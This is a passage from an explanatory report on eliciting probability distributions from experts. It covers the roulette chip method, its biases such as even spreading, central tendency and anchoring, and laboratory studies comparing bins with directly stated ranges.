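| Twice the correct width | 51.3 | 99% | 52 |

The widest of the three ranges has the best hit rate but is the worst by this score. A decision-maker who would suffer badly from a surprise might still prefer it.

Cooke's protocol uses two separate scores. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, explain that an expert's weight is proportional to a calibration score multiplied by an information score. The calibration score compares the share of true values between the expert's quantiles with the shares expected. The information score measures how far the expert's distribution is from a uniform one, which spreads probability evenly over the whole scale:

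information = Σ *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* is the expert's probability for each interval and *q* is the uniform distribution's. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 100 and an expert gives 40, 50 and 60 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The expert's probabilities for the four intervals are 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05, and the uniform distribution's are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The information score is therefore 1.15. An expert who gives 10, 50 and 90 scores 0.04.

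Although the two scores are multiplied, calibration affects an expert's weight more than information does. Suppose the narrow expert answers 20 test questions and the true values fall evenly across the four intervals, so half of them lie outside the 90% range. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which is about 0.0001. If the wide expert is perfectly calibrated, with a score of 1, that expert's weight is more than 200 times as large, despite a much lower information score. Width therefore matters mainly between experts with similar calibration.

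A simpler check is to stretch the directly stated ranges until they are as wide, on average, as those from the new format, and compare hit rates. If the new format still has the higher hit rate, its ranges must be more accurately placed or wider where people know less. Welsh and colleagues didn't make this comparison, so their experiments can't separate those benefits from the effect of extra width.

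## How the roulette method works and what can bias it

In the roulette method, experts place chips in bins, and the share of chips in a bin is their probability that the true value lies there. They don't have to name quantiles, and they can see the whole distribution as they build it. But someone has to choose the bins first, and that choice can change the answers.

### From chips to a curve

*Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* traces the method, also called "trial roulette", to a publication by Gore. The equipment can be simple. In *How Does Reviewing the Evidence Change Veterinary Surgeons' Beliefs*, a study of treatments for lame sheep, vets stuck twenty 5p coins to a laminated sheet with adhesive putty, which made the coins easy to move.

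Dstl sets out the usual steps:

1. The expert gives a range for the quantity.
2. The facilitator divides the range into equal bins, often ten.
3. The expert distributes the chips. Dstl suggests 10 to 20 of them.
4. The facilitator adds up the chips to get the probability below each bin edge, and fits a curve to those probabilities by least squares.
5. The facilitator shows the expert the curve and its 5th and 95th percentiles, as in bisection, and the expert can make changes.

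Suppose an expert gives a range of 20 to 100, and the facilitator provides eight bins and 20 chips.

| Bin | Chips | Probability | Probability of a value below the top of the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 30–40 | 3 | 15% | 20% |
| 40–50 | 6 | 30% | 50% |
| 50–60 | 5 | 25% | 75% |
| 60–70 | 3 | 15% | 90% |
| 70–80 | 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 80–90 | 1 | 5% | 100% |
| 90–100 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

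Half the chips lie below 50, so the median is 50, and three quarters lie below 60, so the upper quartile is 60. The lower quartile falls in the third bin, which runs from 40 to 50. The bins below 40 hold 20% of the probability and the third bin holds 30%, so the 25% point is a sixth of the way through the third bin, at about 42. The median and quartiles match those in the worked example at the start. An expert with perfectly consistent beliefs would give the same answers by either method.

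Unlike the quartiles, the chips also show the expert's view of the tails, with a 90% range from 30 to 80. The fitted curve may not preserve this range. The normal curve that best fits these chips has a mean of about 51 and a standard deviation of about 14, and it gives only a 2% chance of a value above 80, where the expert put 5%. A log-normal curve gives about 4%. The expert may notice the discrepancy if shown the curve's percentiles.

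With 20 chips, each chip is worth 5%, so the expert cannot express a probability between zero and 5%. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of a value above 90 must either leave the last bin empty or more than double that chance. An empty bin could therefore mean "impossible" or "unlikely". The European Food Safety Authority used the roulette method for *Dietary reference values for sodium*. In an illustration in that paper, all 20 chips lie between 6 and 12 on a scale from 5 to 13. According to the caption, this means there is a 100% probability that the true value is in that range.

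According to RDocumentation's *roulette*, an older version of the SHELF software dealt with the problem by ignoring, by default, empty bins and the top edge of the highest bin with chips in it. In the example, the software would keep the 5% chance of a value above 80 but drop the doubtful judgement that nothing lies above 90. The fitted curve would then determine how far the tail extends.

More chips would also help. In *Expert predictions of changes in vegetation condition reveal perceived risks*, ecologists had 100 chips for ten bins and imagined each chip as one of 100 trials of the same scenario. That allows probabilities as small as 1%, although people who give much the same bound for 95% and "almost sure" may not be able to make such fine distinctions. Dong and colleagues point out that fewer chips or wider bins make the task simpler but the distribution coarser.

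Software can also limit how much probability an expert can put at the centre of the distribution. According to Oakley's help page for *elicit*, the current SHELF tool, the default grid has ten bins, each ten cells high. An expert using 20 chips could put at most half of them in one bin, so someone who was 80% sure that the value lay in a single bin would need a taller grid or fewer chips.

### Why some facilitators prefer chips

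Experts often misunderstand quartiles. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) reports that experts were at first asked for the median and quartiles, and that some of their answers produced U-shaped distributions that did not represent their beliefs. This could happen if an expert with a range of 20 to 100 and a median of 50 thought "lower quartile" meant a very low value, and gave quartiles of 25 and 90. A quarter of the probability would then fall between 20 and 25, at 5% per unit, compared with 1% per unit between 25 and 50. Another quarter would be concentrated between 90 and 100.

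Training removed some of these misunderstandings but not all, and the developers came to prefer roulette for individual judgements. In a 2011 Dstl trial session, four analysts used bisection to estimate the road distance from Wembley Stadium to Old Trafford, and they too struggled at first to understand the quartile questions. In roulette, an expert who accidentally built a U-shaped distribution with the chips would see it at once.

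Chips can also show shapes that a few quantiles would hide. An expert who thinks a new law will either pass, with large effects, or fail, with almost none, can build two separate piles. A median and quartiles would give little hint of the gap between them, and most standard curves would fill it in. (The facilitator would have to keep the histogram instead of fitting one of those curves.)

The method is also attractive because experts don't have to give a single central number first. If people anchor on a best estimate they have just stated, this might avoid the problem. *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* cites experiments in which similar formats reduced overconfidence, and suggests that the immediate visual feedback helps.

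### O'Hagan's objections

In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan accepts that experts find roulette simple, particularly if they are used to seeing distributions drawn as curves. But he objects that people tend to spread probability too evenly over the bins, and that they are tempted to arrange the chips into a nice shape instead of thinking carefully about probabilities. This is why the SHELF guidance recommends tertiles or quartiles over roulette, although some SHELF practitioners use roulette.

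Tidying the shape could matter more than it seems. In the example above, the piles are 1, 3, 6, 5, 3, 1, 1 and 0. An expert who moved the chip from the 80–90 bin to the 50–60 bin would get 1, 3, 6, 6, 3, 1, 0 and 0, which is symmetrical. The median would still be 50, but the top of the 90% range would fall from 80 to 70. O'Hagan offers no data on how often people do this. Someone asked for quartiles might also be tempted to make them symmetrical about the median, but a picture probably makes the temptation stronger.

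SHELF's developers still use the roulette format. The release notes on R-universe (2026) describe a new display based on it for the last stage of a workshop, when the group agrees on one distribution. By then, each expert has made private judgements and heard the others' reasons.

### Spreading probability too evenly

Psychologists call the first problem the range–frequency effect. When people assign probabilities to a set of categories, they compromise between what they believe and an equal share for each category. The most likely categories get too little and the others too much. The answers also change if the categories are divided differently.

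O'Hagan cites a 1978 experiment in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people why a car might fail to start. One group assigned probabilities to seven categories of fault. Another group assigned them to the first three of those categories and a fourth, "all other problems". The second group gave higher probabilities to the first three.

Spreading probability evenly across the categories would explain this, since three categories would get three quarters of it in a list of four but only three sevenths in a list of seven. Memory would also explain it, because people who read only "all other problems" may not think of the faults that the longer list named, and so may underestimate how likely those faults are.

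Numerical categories avoid that difficulty, because nobody forgets that values below 50 exist. O'Hagan gave participants in a training course a table of China's medal totals at every previous summer Olympics and asked for probabilities for its total at the next one. One version had eight categories, the lowest being "less than 60". The other had nine, with that category split into "between 50 and 59" and "less than 50". The average probability of fewer than 60 medals was 0.077 with one category and 0.104 with two. He warns that the sample was small and that the result proves nothing by itself.

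Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, turns the idea into a formula:

reported probability = (1 − *w*) × belief + *w* × even share

The even share is the number of categories that make up the event, divided by the total number of categories. The weight *w* is 0 for someone who reports exactly what they believe and 1 for someone who ignores their beliefs and spreads the probability equally.

In the medals exercise, the even share of "fewer than 60" was 1/8 in one version and 2/9 in the other, a difference of 0.097. The average answers differed by 0.027. If the two groups had the same beliefs, *w* was 0.027 / 0.097, or about 0.28, and the participants' real probability was about 0.06, lower than the average answer in either version.

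Zihlmann varied the categories in four larger experiments and estimated *w* in the same way. In the table, the first figure in each pair comes from the version with the smaller even share.

| Event | People | Even share | Average answer | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer drew a ball from urn A | 104 | 1/3, 1/2 | 46%, 50% | 0.26 |
| The participant ranks first in a group of four | 101 | 1/4, 1/2 | 22%, 38% | 0.64 |
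| A World Cup match has a given result | 415 | 1/2, 2/3 | 54%, 62% | 0.45 |
| German inflation is between −2% and 2% | 2,477 | 2/10, 6/14 | 5.67%, 8.65% | 0.13 |

The ranking experiment shows that the choice of categories can badly mislead researchers. Exactly a quarter of people rank first in a group of four, so the probabilities people give for ranking first should average 25%. Participants who divided their probability between "first" and "not first" seemed to overrate themselves greatly, while those who gave a probability for each of the four ranks did not. Zihlmann paid for accurate answers in every experiment except the inflation survey, which the German central bank ran, so paying for accuracy did not prevent the effect.

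The weight was lowest for inflation. The survey took place in June 2022, when German inflation was 7.9%. Zihlmann suggests the effect was small because inflation below 2% seemed very unlikely. People may spread less probability onto values they have almost ruled out.

An analyst who knows *w* can reverse the formula to recover the belief. For inflation, this gives about 3.5% in both versions. The two figures have to agree because Zihlmann chose *w* to explain the difference between them. He also checked the corrected probabilities against other evidence. In the urn experiment, where the laws of probability determine the right answer, about 80% of the corrected answers were at least as close to it as the originals. For the football matches, the correction reduced the average absolute error by 0.05, from 0.39, but left the average squared error unchanged.

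This correction would be hard to use on one expert's chips. If the expert leaves one of eight bins empty and the analyst assumes a weight of 0.2, the corrected probability for that bin is −3%. The expert clearly did not give that bin an equal share. Zihlmann also notes that the formula may fail for extreme probabilities, which the end bins usually contain.

### How even spreading can look like better calibration

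Suppose the chips in the example showed the expert's real beliefs, but the expert had reported a mixture of 80% those beliefs and 20% an even spread. Each of the eight bins would lose a fifth of its probability and gain 2.5 points. The bin from 40 to 50 would fall from 30% to 26.5%, and the empty bin at the top would rise to 2.5%. (With only 20 chips, the expert would have to round these figures.)

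| Answer | Median | Range between quartiles | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real beliefs | 50 | 42 to 60 | 30 to 80 |
| 20% spread over eight bins from 20 to 100 | 51 | 42 to 63 | 28 to 86 |
| 20% spread over sixteen bins from 20 to 180 | 53 | 43 to 68 | 30 to 140 |

With eight bins, the range between the quartiles becomes about 20% wider. If the expert was as overconfident as Alpert and Raiffa's students, this would raise the hit rate for 50% ranges from a third to about 39%, even though the expert had not thought any harder about the uncertainty. The same widening would make a well-calibrated expert underconfident, with a hit rate of about 58% for 50% ranges.

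The last row of the table shows how much the result depends on the grid. The expert's beliefs and the weight on an even spread are the same as in the row above, but the facilitator has added eight bins that the expert considers irrelevant. Adding them raises the top of the 90% range from 86 to 140.

Spreading probability evenly across the bins can also make a distribution narrower. Dong and colleagues describe methods that concentrate the bins around the median or the most likely value, to get more detail where most of the probability lies. Suppose the facilitator used one bin from 20 to 40, four narrow bins between 40 and 60, and one bin from 60 to 100, and the expert believed there was a 55% chance that the value lay between 40 and 60. Two thirds of the bins cover that range, so an answer that gave 80% weight to the expert's belief and 20% to an even spread across the bins would raise the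 probability there to 57%. With eight equal bins, the same mixture would lower it to 49%. If an experiment finds less overconfidence with bins, the result may therefore depend on the particular bins used as well as on the format.

Most of Zihlmann's participants typed in percentages. *Trial Roulette* (Rakow, O'Hagan and Buck, 2006) tested the effect with poker chips. In three studies, 121 people produced over 700 distributions by placing chips on a printed grid. The researchers varied the number of chips (20 or 33), the number of bins covering a given range of values, and whether a bin's printed width was proportional to the range of values it covered.

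The number of chips and the look of the bins had no systematic effect, but the number of bins did. In 77% of 52 comparisons between groups, people gave a region more probability when it had two or three bins than when it had one, and less in only 4%. This is better evidence than the medals exercise that the tendency to spread probability evenly across bins affects the roulette method itself.

People were also very consistent when they judged the same quantity twice, with a median correlation of 0.94 between their two sets of probabilities. Rakow and colleagues call the method promising and say that even participants with little statistical knowledge found it easy. But consistent answers can still be inaccurate, because someone who spreads probability too evenly on the same grid will probably do so both times.

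### A pull towards the middle

Bins can also produce distributions that are too narrow. In *Central tendency bias in belief elicitation* (Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues, 2020), 379 people bid in an auction against a computer that was equally likely to make any bid in its range. Participants had to pass a test on this before they started. They then divided 100 points between five equal bins to show how likely they thought the computer's bid was to fall in each. The correct answer was 20 points per bin.

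More than 72% of them answered differently, mostly by building a peak in the middle. In the main version of the experiment, people gave the five bins 12%, 22%, 30%, 24% and 12% of the probability on average. They were overconfident in the sense used here, because they gave the middle three bins 76% of the probability when only 60% of the computer's bids would fall there.

Spreading probability evenly across the bins cannot explain this, because it would have led people to the right answer. Crosetto and colleagues also do not think that participants misunderstood the task or responded to the way they were paid. People's reported probabilities were related to how they had bid, which suggests that many of them really expected a bid near the middle. If so, quantile questions might have revealed the same false belief. The experiment had no group that answered in quantiles, so it cannot show whether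 the bin format caused the error.

For an expert with a single-peaked belief, the two biases would have opposite effects on the width of the distribution. They could partly cancel, but would not necessarily cancel exactly. Both would move the median towards the middle of the grid. In the example, the middle is 60 and the expert's median is 50, so both would raise it.

### Bins as anchors

The numbers printed on the bins could also act as anchors. In a separate experiment in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, Eyting and Schmidt (2020) found that the position and length of the intervals strongly affected both the mean and the standard deviation of people's distributions. They argue that no single set of intervals can suit everyone when people's beliefs differ.

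Their main experiment compared intervals with a method in which participants make several predictions of the same number, with different penalties for guessing too high and too low. This method uses neither bins nor probabilities. Suppose you have to predict how many days a project will take, and the penalty per day is three times as large for guessing too low as for guessing too high. Your best prediction is then your 0.75 quantile, because 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. Changing the ratio of the penalties elicits other quantiles.

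Participants answered faster this way and found it easier, and their answers were more consistent with a later decision. When Eyting and Schmidt gave people more information, accuracy improved more with the predictions than with the intervals, perhaps because people who saw intervals stayed too close to the printed numbers. Neither method was better on every measure, but the results show that a method can avoid the word "quartile" without using bins.

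The anchoring problem may be smaller in SHELF, where the bins divide a range that comes from the experts. But an expert who gave a range of 20 to 100 has not suggested that 30, 40 or 50 are important values. Eyting and Schmidt add that fitting the intervals to each person can itself influence the answers and makes people harder to compare.

### The range still comes first

Question order is still an issue in the roulette method, because the expert has to give a range before the bins can be set. A range that is too narrow does more damage here than in the quartile method. If an expert's range is 20 to 100 and the true value is 120, no arrangement of chips can give 120 any probability, whereas a curve fitted to quartiles can extend beyond the range.

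Advice on setting the range differs. In SHELF, the facilitator challenges experts to widen it. MATCH's *Uncertainty Elicitation Tool* is a website based on an earlier version of the SHELF software. Its instructions say "The smaller the range, the better", provided the expert is certain that the range contains the true value. Small bins give more detail, but this advice could encourage the narrow ranges that the SHELF challenge is meant to prevent.

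Some versions of the roulette method ask for a best estimate first. *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* describes one by Johnson and colleagues, in which doctors estimating patients' chances of survival marked their best estimate with an X, then marked its lower and upper limits, and then placed 20 stickers. The concern about anchoring on a best estimate therefore applies to this version too.

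Before the expert places any chips, a facilitator can also check whether the expert has a distribution to express. Ren, Oakley and Stevens (2017), in *Incorporating genuine prior information about between-study heterogeneity*, first ask for the largest plausible value, then ask whether the expert thinks some values below it are more likely than others. If the expert cannot say, Ren et al. use a standard distribution cut off at that maximum. This avoids mistaking an even spread of chips for a considered judgement when the expert had no idea where to put them.

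Open-ended bins, such as "more than 119" in the medals exercise, would let experts place chips beyond the range they first gave. A facilitator could also extend the grid well past that range. But with every extra bin, experts have another place to put chips that don't reflect their beliefs, as the sixteen-bin example shows.

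## Laboratory tests of bins against directly stated ranges

Spreading probability evenly across bins can raise hit rates without making anyone less confident, so laboratory tests need to separate three questions: whether ranges taken from bins have better hit rates, whether building a distribution makes people less confident, and whether bins weaken anchors. Ranges taken from bins have usually had better hit rates, and in one large experiment bins weakened an anchor. But in the largest series of experiments, people who filled in bins ended up slightly more confident in their best guesses than people who did not.

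### Hit rates

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, argue that people who state a range overlook extreme values, and that bins force them to consider each one. As an example of this oversight, they cite an online calculator from the US mortgage company Freddie Mac that rejected any forecast that a home would lose value, although average US prices had been falling since 2007.

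In Haran and colleagues' first experiment, 103 people in Pittsburgh forecast the city's high temperature on a day one month away. Each person gave a 90% range, separate 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles, and probabilities adding up to 100% for nine bins, from "below 40°F" to "110°F or above". To get a 90% range from the bins, the researchers started with the most likely bin and added its neighbours until the total reached 90%, counting only a fraction of the last bin.

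The ranges from the bins contained the actual temperature 88% of the time, compared with 74% for each of the other formats. The bins did better than the stated ranges partly because their ranges were wider, averaging 32 degrees against 24. The quantile ranges were about as wide as those from the bins, averaging 33 degrees, but their widths varied much more from person to person, which lowers the hit rate.

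In a second experiment, 116 online workers, paid five cents each, forecast the temperature in Washington, DC. The hit rate was 74% with bins and 29% for stated 90% ranges. Only 24 people stated a range, so the 45-point difference has a margin of error of about 20 points, but it is still too large to be chance. People who used bins were still overconfident.

In each experiment, the true answer was almost the same for every participant. Actual temperatures were between 67 and 73 degrees in Pittsburgh and between 31 and 40 in Washington, so each hit rate reflects performance on nearly a single question. The middle bin in Pittsburgh was 70–79 degrees and the Washington grids were centred on about 35, so a pull towards the middle of the grid would have moved answers closer to the truth. This probably doesn't explain much of the gain, because the centres of the ranges were not reliably closer to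 the truth with bins than without. Haran and colleagues also report less overconfidence with bins in a third experiment, which included more extreme true values.

The Washington experiment also provides some evidence about even spreading. Two groups used ten-degree bins, which covered 100 degrees for one group and 200 for the other. If people's beliefs had followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and they had given 20% weight to an even spread, their 90% ranges would have been about 53 degrees wide on the short grid and 100 on the long one. The actual averages were 33.4 and 33.5. The groups were small, so the margin of error is about 9 degrees, but that still rules out an effect of that size. These participants may have put unwarranted probability in bins next to the ones they believed in, but they can't have spread much of it over the whole grid.

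An online experiment with 619 adults compared the formats on a task where the right answer was a whole distribution. Participants watched 100 numbers from 1 to 10, each shown for 0.6 seconds, as if balls were being drawn from a large bag. They then predicted another 100 draws from the same bag. One group built a histogram by placing 100 virtual balls in ten bins. Another group imagined the new balls lined up from lowest to highest and stated the values of the 1st, 11th, 26th, 50th, 75th, 90th and 100th. The table compares the groups' answers for those seven positions and the 80% ranges those answers imply.

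| Measure | Histogram | Direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in units | 0.94 | 2.09 |
| Answers exactly right | 49% | 26% |
| Answers wrong by 3 or more | 11% | 33% |
| Share of the numbers inside the 80% ranges | 82% | 48% |

Much of the difference came from confusion. About 60% of the people who answered direct questions gave values out of order, for example a 75th ball lower than the 50th. With those people excluded, the average error from direct questions was still 26% larger than with the histogram. A third group stated only a lower and an upper bound for a single draw. After a similar exclusion, their 80% ranges covered 65% of the numbers.

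The histogram also reduced the effect of the order in which the numbers appeared, which should not have mattered. Showing the same 100 numbers in a different order moved the direct answers by an average of 1.2 units and the histogram answers by 0.4.

This is the best result for bins in any of these experiments, but the task was unusually favourable to them. The ten bins were the ten possible values, so nobody had to choose a grid. Participants had also just seen all the evidence, so they needed to report how much the numbers varied and hardly needed to allow for their own ignorance. Allowing for ignorance is the main task for an expert who estimates a single unknown quantity.

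### Real variation and personal ignorance

Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, studied questions that involve both kinds of uncertainty. One of the researchers, Moore, helped develop the bin method. They illustrate the problem with an imaginary judge who estimates the finishing time of a runner picked at random from the 2016 Boston Marathon. The percentages in the table follow from their figures.

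| Finishing time | Judge's probability | Actual share of runners |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3:00 | 5% | 5.5% |
| 3:00–3:59 | 12% | 57.6% |
| 4:00–4:59 | 25% | 28.7% |
| 5:00–5:59 | 38% | 7.8% |
| 6:00 or more | 20% | 0.4% |

Whether this judge is too confident depends on the standard of comparison. The judge looks cautious next to the actual spread of times, having put 38% in the bin they thought most likely when the fullest bin held 57.6% of runners. But the judge was badly overconfident in terms of calibration, because the bin they gave 38% held only 7.8% of runners. They gave their top two bins a total of 63%, and those bins held 36.5% of runners.

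Soll and colleagues measure concentration with a version of the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality. They rank the bins from most to least likely and plot the running total of probability against the share of bins counted so far. If *J* is the area under that line and *N* is the number of bins, then

concentration = *N* / (*N* − 1) × (2*J* − 1)

The score is 0 if every bin has the same probability and 1 if a single bin has all of it. The judge's distribution scores 0.40 and the real one scores 0.69. Adding up the real shares in the judge's order gives −0.12, which is negative because the bins the judge thought most likely held so few runners. Half the difference between 0.40 and −0.12 is 0.26, so the judge's probabilities for the judge's top one, two, three and four bins were too high by an average of 26 percentage points.

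A calibrated person who doesn't know the real distribution perfectly has to give a wider one. Suppose someone knows the shape of the marathon results but thinks the centre is equally likely to be where it really is or an hour later. They should average the two possibilities, which puts about 43% (the average of 28.7% and 57.6%) in the bin from 4:00 to 4:59. That is the most they should put in any bin, compared with 57.6% in the fullest bin of the real results.

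In the first of three experiments, 594 people used sliders to give distributions for a randomly chosen person, home or day in a US city. They estimated commuting times, education, incomes, home prices and temperatures. On average, the distributions were about as concentrated as the real ones (0.44 against 0.40), which was much too concentrated for people who didn't know the cities well. The calibrated score was 0.24, so their probabilities were about 10 points too high on average.

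Half of the participants also learned the true median for each question, which made them more accurate. The others should have given wider distributions because they knew less, but both groups' distributions were equally concentrated. In a second experiment, some people learned the most common bin for the first three questions but not for the next three, and their distributions were no wider without it.

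The third experiment helps to explain why. One group estimated what share of people fell in the most common bin, whichever it was. Their average answer was 42%, close to the true 41%. The other group chose the bin they thought most common and estimated the chance that a random person fell in it. They should have given lower figures, because they might have chosen the wrong bin, but their average was 41%. Only 28% of people were in the bins they chose.

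Some of the second group did allow for doubt about their choice. When Soll and colleagues asked people how sure they were of their choice, those who were "not at all confident" gave probabilities 14 points below the first group's answers. But those who were "extremely confident" gave probabilities 15 points above them, although even complete certainty about the choice would only justify equal answers. People seem to average their sense of how much the world varies with their sense of how much they know, when ignorance should only widen a distribution.

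None of these experiments included a group that stated ranges directly, so bins may still have reduced overconfidence. But even people who had passed a test on using the sliders were still overconfident. The results also suggest that a facilitator could ask how far wrong the centre of the expert's distribution might be, which is more specific than "think about the extremes", because people seem to underestimate that error more than they underestimate real variation.

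### Confidence after building a distribution

In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (2023), Hu and Simmons object to comparing ranges taken from bins with ranges that people state directly, because the two come from different tasks. People faced with a row of bins may feel obliged to put something in most of them. Hu and Simmons therefore asked all participants for a best guess, asked some of them for a belief distribution as well, and then measured everyone's confidence in the guess with the same questions. They expected to confirm that constructing a distribution reduces overconfidence.

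Hu and Simmons ran ten preregistered studies with more than 11,000 people. Participants predicted American football and basketball results, or the percentage of other respondents who would, for example, prefer Thanksgiving to Christmas. They rated their confidence from 1 to 9 and estimated the chance that their guess was right, which usually meant within 5 points of the true answer. The table shows the nine studies that included a group with no distribution or range to fill in. Its accuracy figures come from the supplement's comparison of participants' stated chances with how often they were right. For Studies 4 and 5, the table averages two versions of the questions.

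| Study | Stated chance, no distribution | Stated chance, with distribution | Guesses right, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, football | 59% | 63% | 39% / 36% |
| 3, preferences, guess first | 47% | 51% | 23% / 23% |
| 3, preferences, guess last | 47% | 52% | 23% / 23% |
| 4, preferences | 54% | 53% | 16% / 17% |
| 5, preferences | 62% | 66% | 43% / 44% |
| 6, football | 49% | 51% | 25% / 27% |
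| 7, preferences | 47% | 50% | 26% / 26% |
| 8, preferences | 50% | 52% | 17% / 19% |
| 9, basketball | 57% | 62% | 33% / 35% |
| 10, basketball | 56% | 61% | 42% / 42% |

Pooled, these studies show a rise of about 3 percentage points in the stated chance of being right, with a margin of error of about 1 point. Confidence ratings rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points on the nine-point scale in every study except Study 4, where they hardly changed. These effects are small, but they are the opposite of what the bin method's developers expected. Participants were already overconfident and their accuracy hardly changed, so the extra confidence made calibration worse. Study 1, which compared a distribution only with a stated 90% range, found no reliable difference in confidence.

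Question order made little difference here too. In Study 3, confidence rose by about the same amount whether people made their guess before or after filling in the bins. Confidence also rose in Study 10, where the guess came last. So people can't have been using the bins only to justify a number they had already written down.

The later studies separated considering the bins from assigning probabilities to them. Some people only ticked every bin that might contain the answer, which slightly lowered their confidence ratings in Study 8 and had no reliable effect in Studies 9 and 10. Others ticked the possible bins and then assigned probabilities, and their stated chance of being right was about 5 points higher than that of people who did neither. The increase in confidence therefore seems to come from assigning probabilities rather than from considering the alternatives.

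Hu and Simmons suggest that people reassure themselves while doing the task. Most participants put more than half of their probability in the three bins closest to their guess, and could then see how unlikely they had made everything else. In two exploratory studies, most people whose confidence rose said the task had made their prediction seem more likely or the alternatives less plausible. Many of those whose confidence fell said they had noticed outcomes they hadn't considered before. The effect was largest for the first prediction and shrank over the next three, so practice may reduce it.

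The same studies support the argument about unwanted probability. Of the people who ticked the possible bins before assigning probabilities, 62% in Study 9 and 65% in Study 10 gave some probability to a bin they had left unticked a page earlier. Some may have changed their minds, or ticked only the outcomes they took seriously. The figures also don't show how much probability went to unticked bins, so it may account for a little or a lot of the gain in hit rates.

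In most of the studies that allowed the comparison, people's distributions also implied wider 90% ranges than other people stated directly, as Haran and colleagues had found. People can be more confident in their best guess and still give a wider range, because that confidence depends on the centre of the distribution and the range depends on its tails. If a person's beliefs follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10, there is a 38% chance that the truth is within 5 of the centre, and the 90% range is 33 wide. A curve with a sharper peak and heavier tails, such as a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 7.7, raises the chance to 44% and widens the range to 36.

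So the confidence measures show that a better hit rate doesn't prove people have become more aware of their ignorance, although they don't show that the wider ranges are false. Haran and colleagues' one piece of evidence for greater awareness was that people who had used bins for some questions gave wider ranges when they later stated them directly. Hu and Simmons couldn't replicate this result with 1,915 people.

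An analyst who puts the expert's chips into a model uses the distribution and can ignore how confident the expert feels. But a little extra confidence might do harm if the expert then has to defend a view in a group discussion or make the decision. Hu and Simmons tested only online participants and don't claim that experts would react the same way.

### Anchors

Bins might also reduce the influence of a number people have just heard. Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024) tested this with 732 people in the United States in *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, a working paper from University College Dublin. They asked about the price of a double room for one night in four-star hotels in central Rome. Most participants first said whether the average price was higher or lower than a given figure, $134 for some and $546 for others.

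Some then stated the average price. Others drew the distribution of prices on a click-and-drag histogram with 16 bins of $50 each. They clicked on a blank chart to set the heights of a few bars. The program joined these points to fill in the other bars and rescaled them all so that they always added up to 100%.

| Answer | After $134 | After $546 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated average | $292 | $481 | $189 |
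| Average calculated from the histogram | $339 | $418 | $80 |

The anchor moved the stated averages 2.4 times as far as it moved the averages from the histograms. The histogram averages were also closer to the true figure of $279.50, by over $30 per person with either anchor.

Even spreading could explain part of this, because it would pull every average towards $400, the middle of the grid, and so shrink the difference between the groups. But for even spreading alone to reduce the difference from $189 to $80, people would have had to give 58% weight to an even spread, more than Zihlmann found in three of his four experiments. Holm and colleagues suggest other reasons: drawing a distribution takes more thought, and a histogram is less like the anchor than a single figure is.

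The anchors also made the histograms narrower. Their average standard deviation was $151 among people who saw no anchor, $141 after the low one and $134 after the high one. This isn't evidence of greater overconfidence, because the histograms described how prices varied between hotels, not how unsure people were about the average price. So it doesn't contradict Block and Harper's view that an anchor can move a range without narrowing it.

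Everyone later answered in the other format too. The anchor moved stated averages by about $190 when people gave them first and by $145 when they had already drawn a histogram. The difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it only weakly suggests that a facilitator who needs a single figure might do better to ask for the distribution first. The experiment can't show whether bins resist anchors better than quartiles, because nobody gave quartiles.

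### Chips and sliders

The experiments with bins used different tools, and the tool affects the answers. Hu and Simmons (2024) compared sliders with the Distribution Builder in another ten preregistered studies with 14,553 participants. In the Distribution Builder, people click to add markers to columns, much as they would place chips in the roulette method. It usually produced more accurate distributions than the sliders did.

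The main exceptions were distributions with most of their values at the low end. Hu and Simmons suggest a reason in *What Is The Best Way to Elicit Belief Distributions?*, a poster on the early studies. They recorded the order in which people filled in the bins and found that slider users were more likely to start with the lowest bin. Slider users also put more probability in that bin, which is a mistake unless low values are common.

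One study tested this by turning the sliders upside down. In it, 1,787 people saw a set of numbers and then tried to reproduce its distribution. The table gives their average error, as reported in the supplement to Hu and Simmons's *Different Methods Elicit Different Belief Distributions*. The error is the largest gap between a person's cumulative probabilities and the true ones, so a perfect answer scores 0.

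| Where most values lay | Distribution Builder | Sliders, lowest bin first | Sliders, highest bin first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| High end | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Sliders did about as well as the Distribution Builder when the common values came first on the screen, and worse when they came last. The differences are modest, but a facilitator can't know in advance which values are common, and so can't know which layout will work better.

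Hu and Simmons's 2023 studies and the experiments by Soll and colleagues used sliders, which limits how far their results apply to roulette. Adding chips one at a time might raise confidence more or less than dragging a bar does, but the comparisons of the two tools measured only accuracy.

Accuracy also differs from calibration. In one study, 1,564 people answered questions that each had a single true value, as in an expert elicitation. For questions where the answer was near the middle of the scale, the probability they assigned was on average 1.04 bins from the correct one with the Distribution Builder and 1.13 with sliders. But people can lower their expected distance by putting all their probability in the bin that contains their median, so this measure rewards overconfidence and can't show whether chips reduce it.

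## Comparisons among practising experts and the guidance drawn from them

Researchers who study practising experts have mostly recorded whether the experts liked a method and could repeat their answers, but have seldom checked whether the experts' ranges contained the true value. Advice to use chips or quartiles therefore rests largely on ease of use and on what earlier projects did. The most direct measurement of accuracy behind this guidance comes from an experiment with simulated patients, in which the two kinds of question did about equally well.

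### Why experts are harder to test

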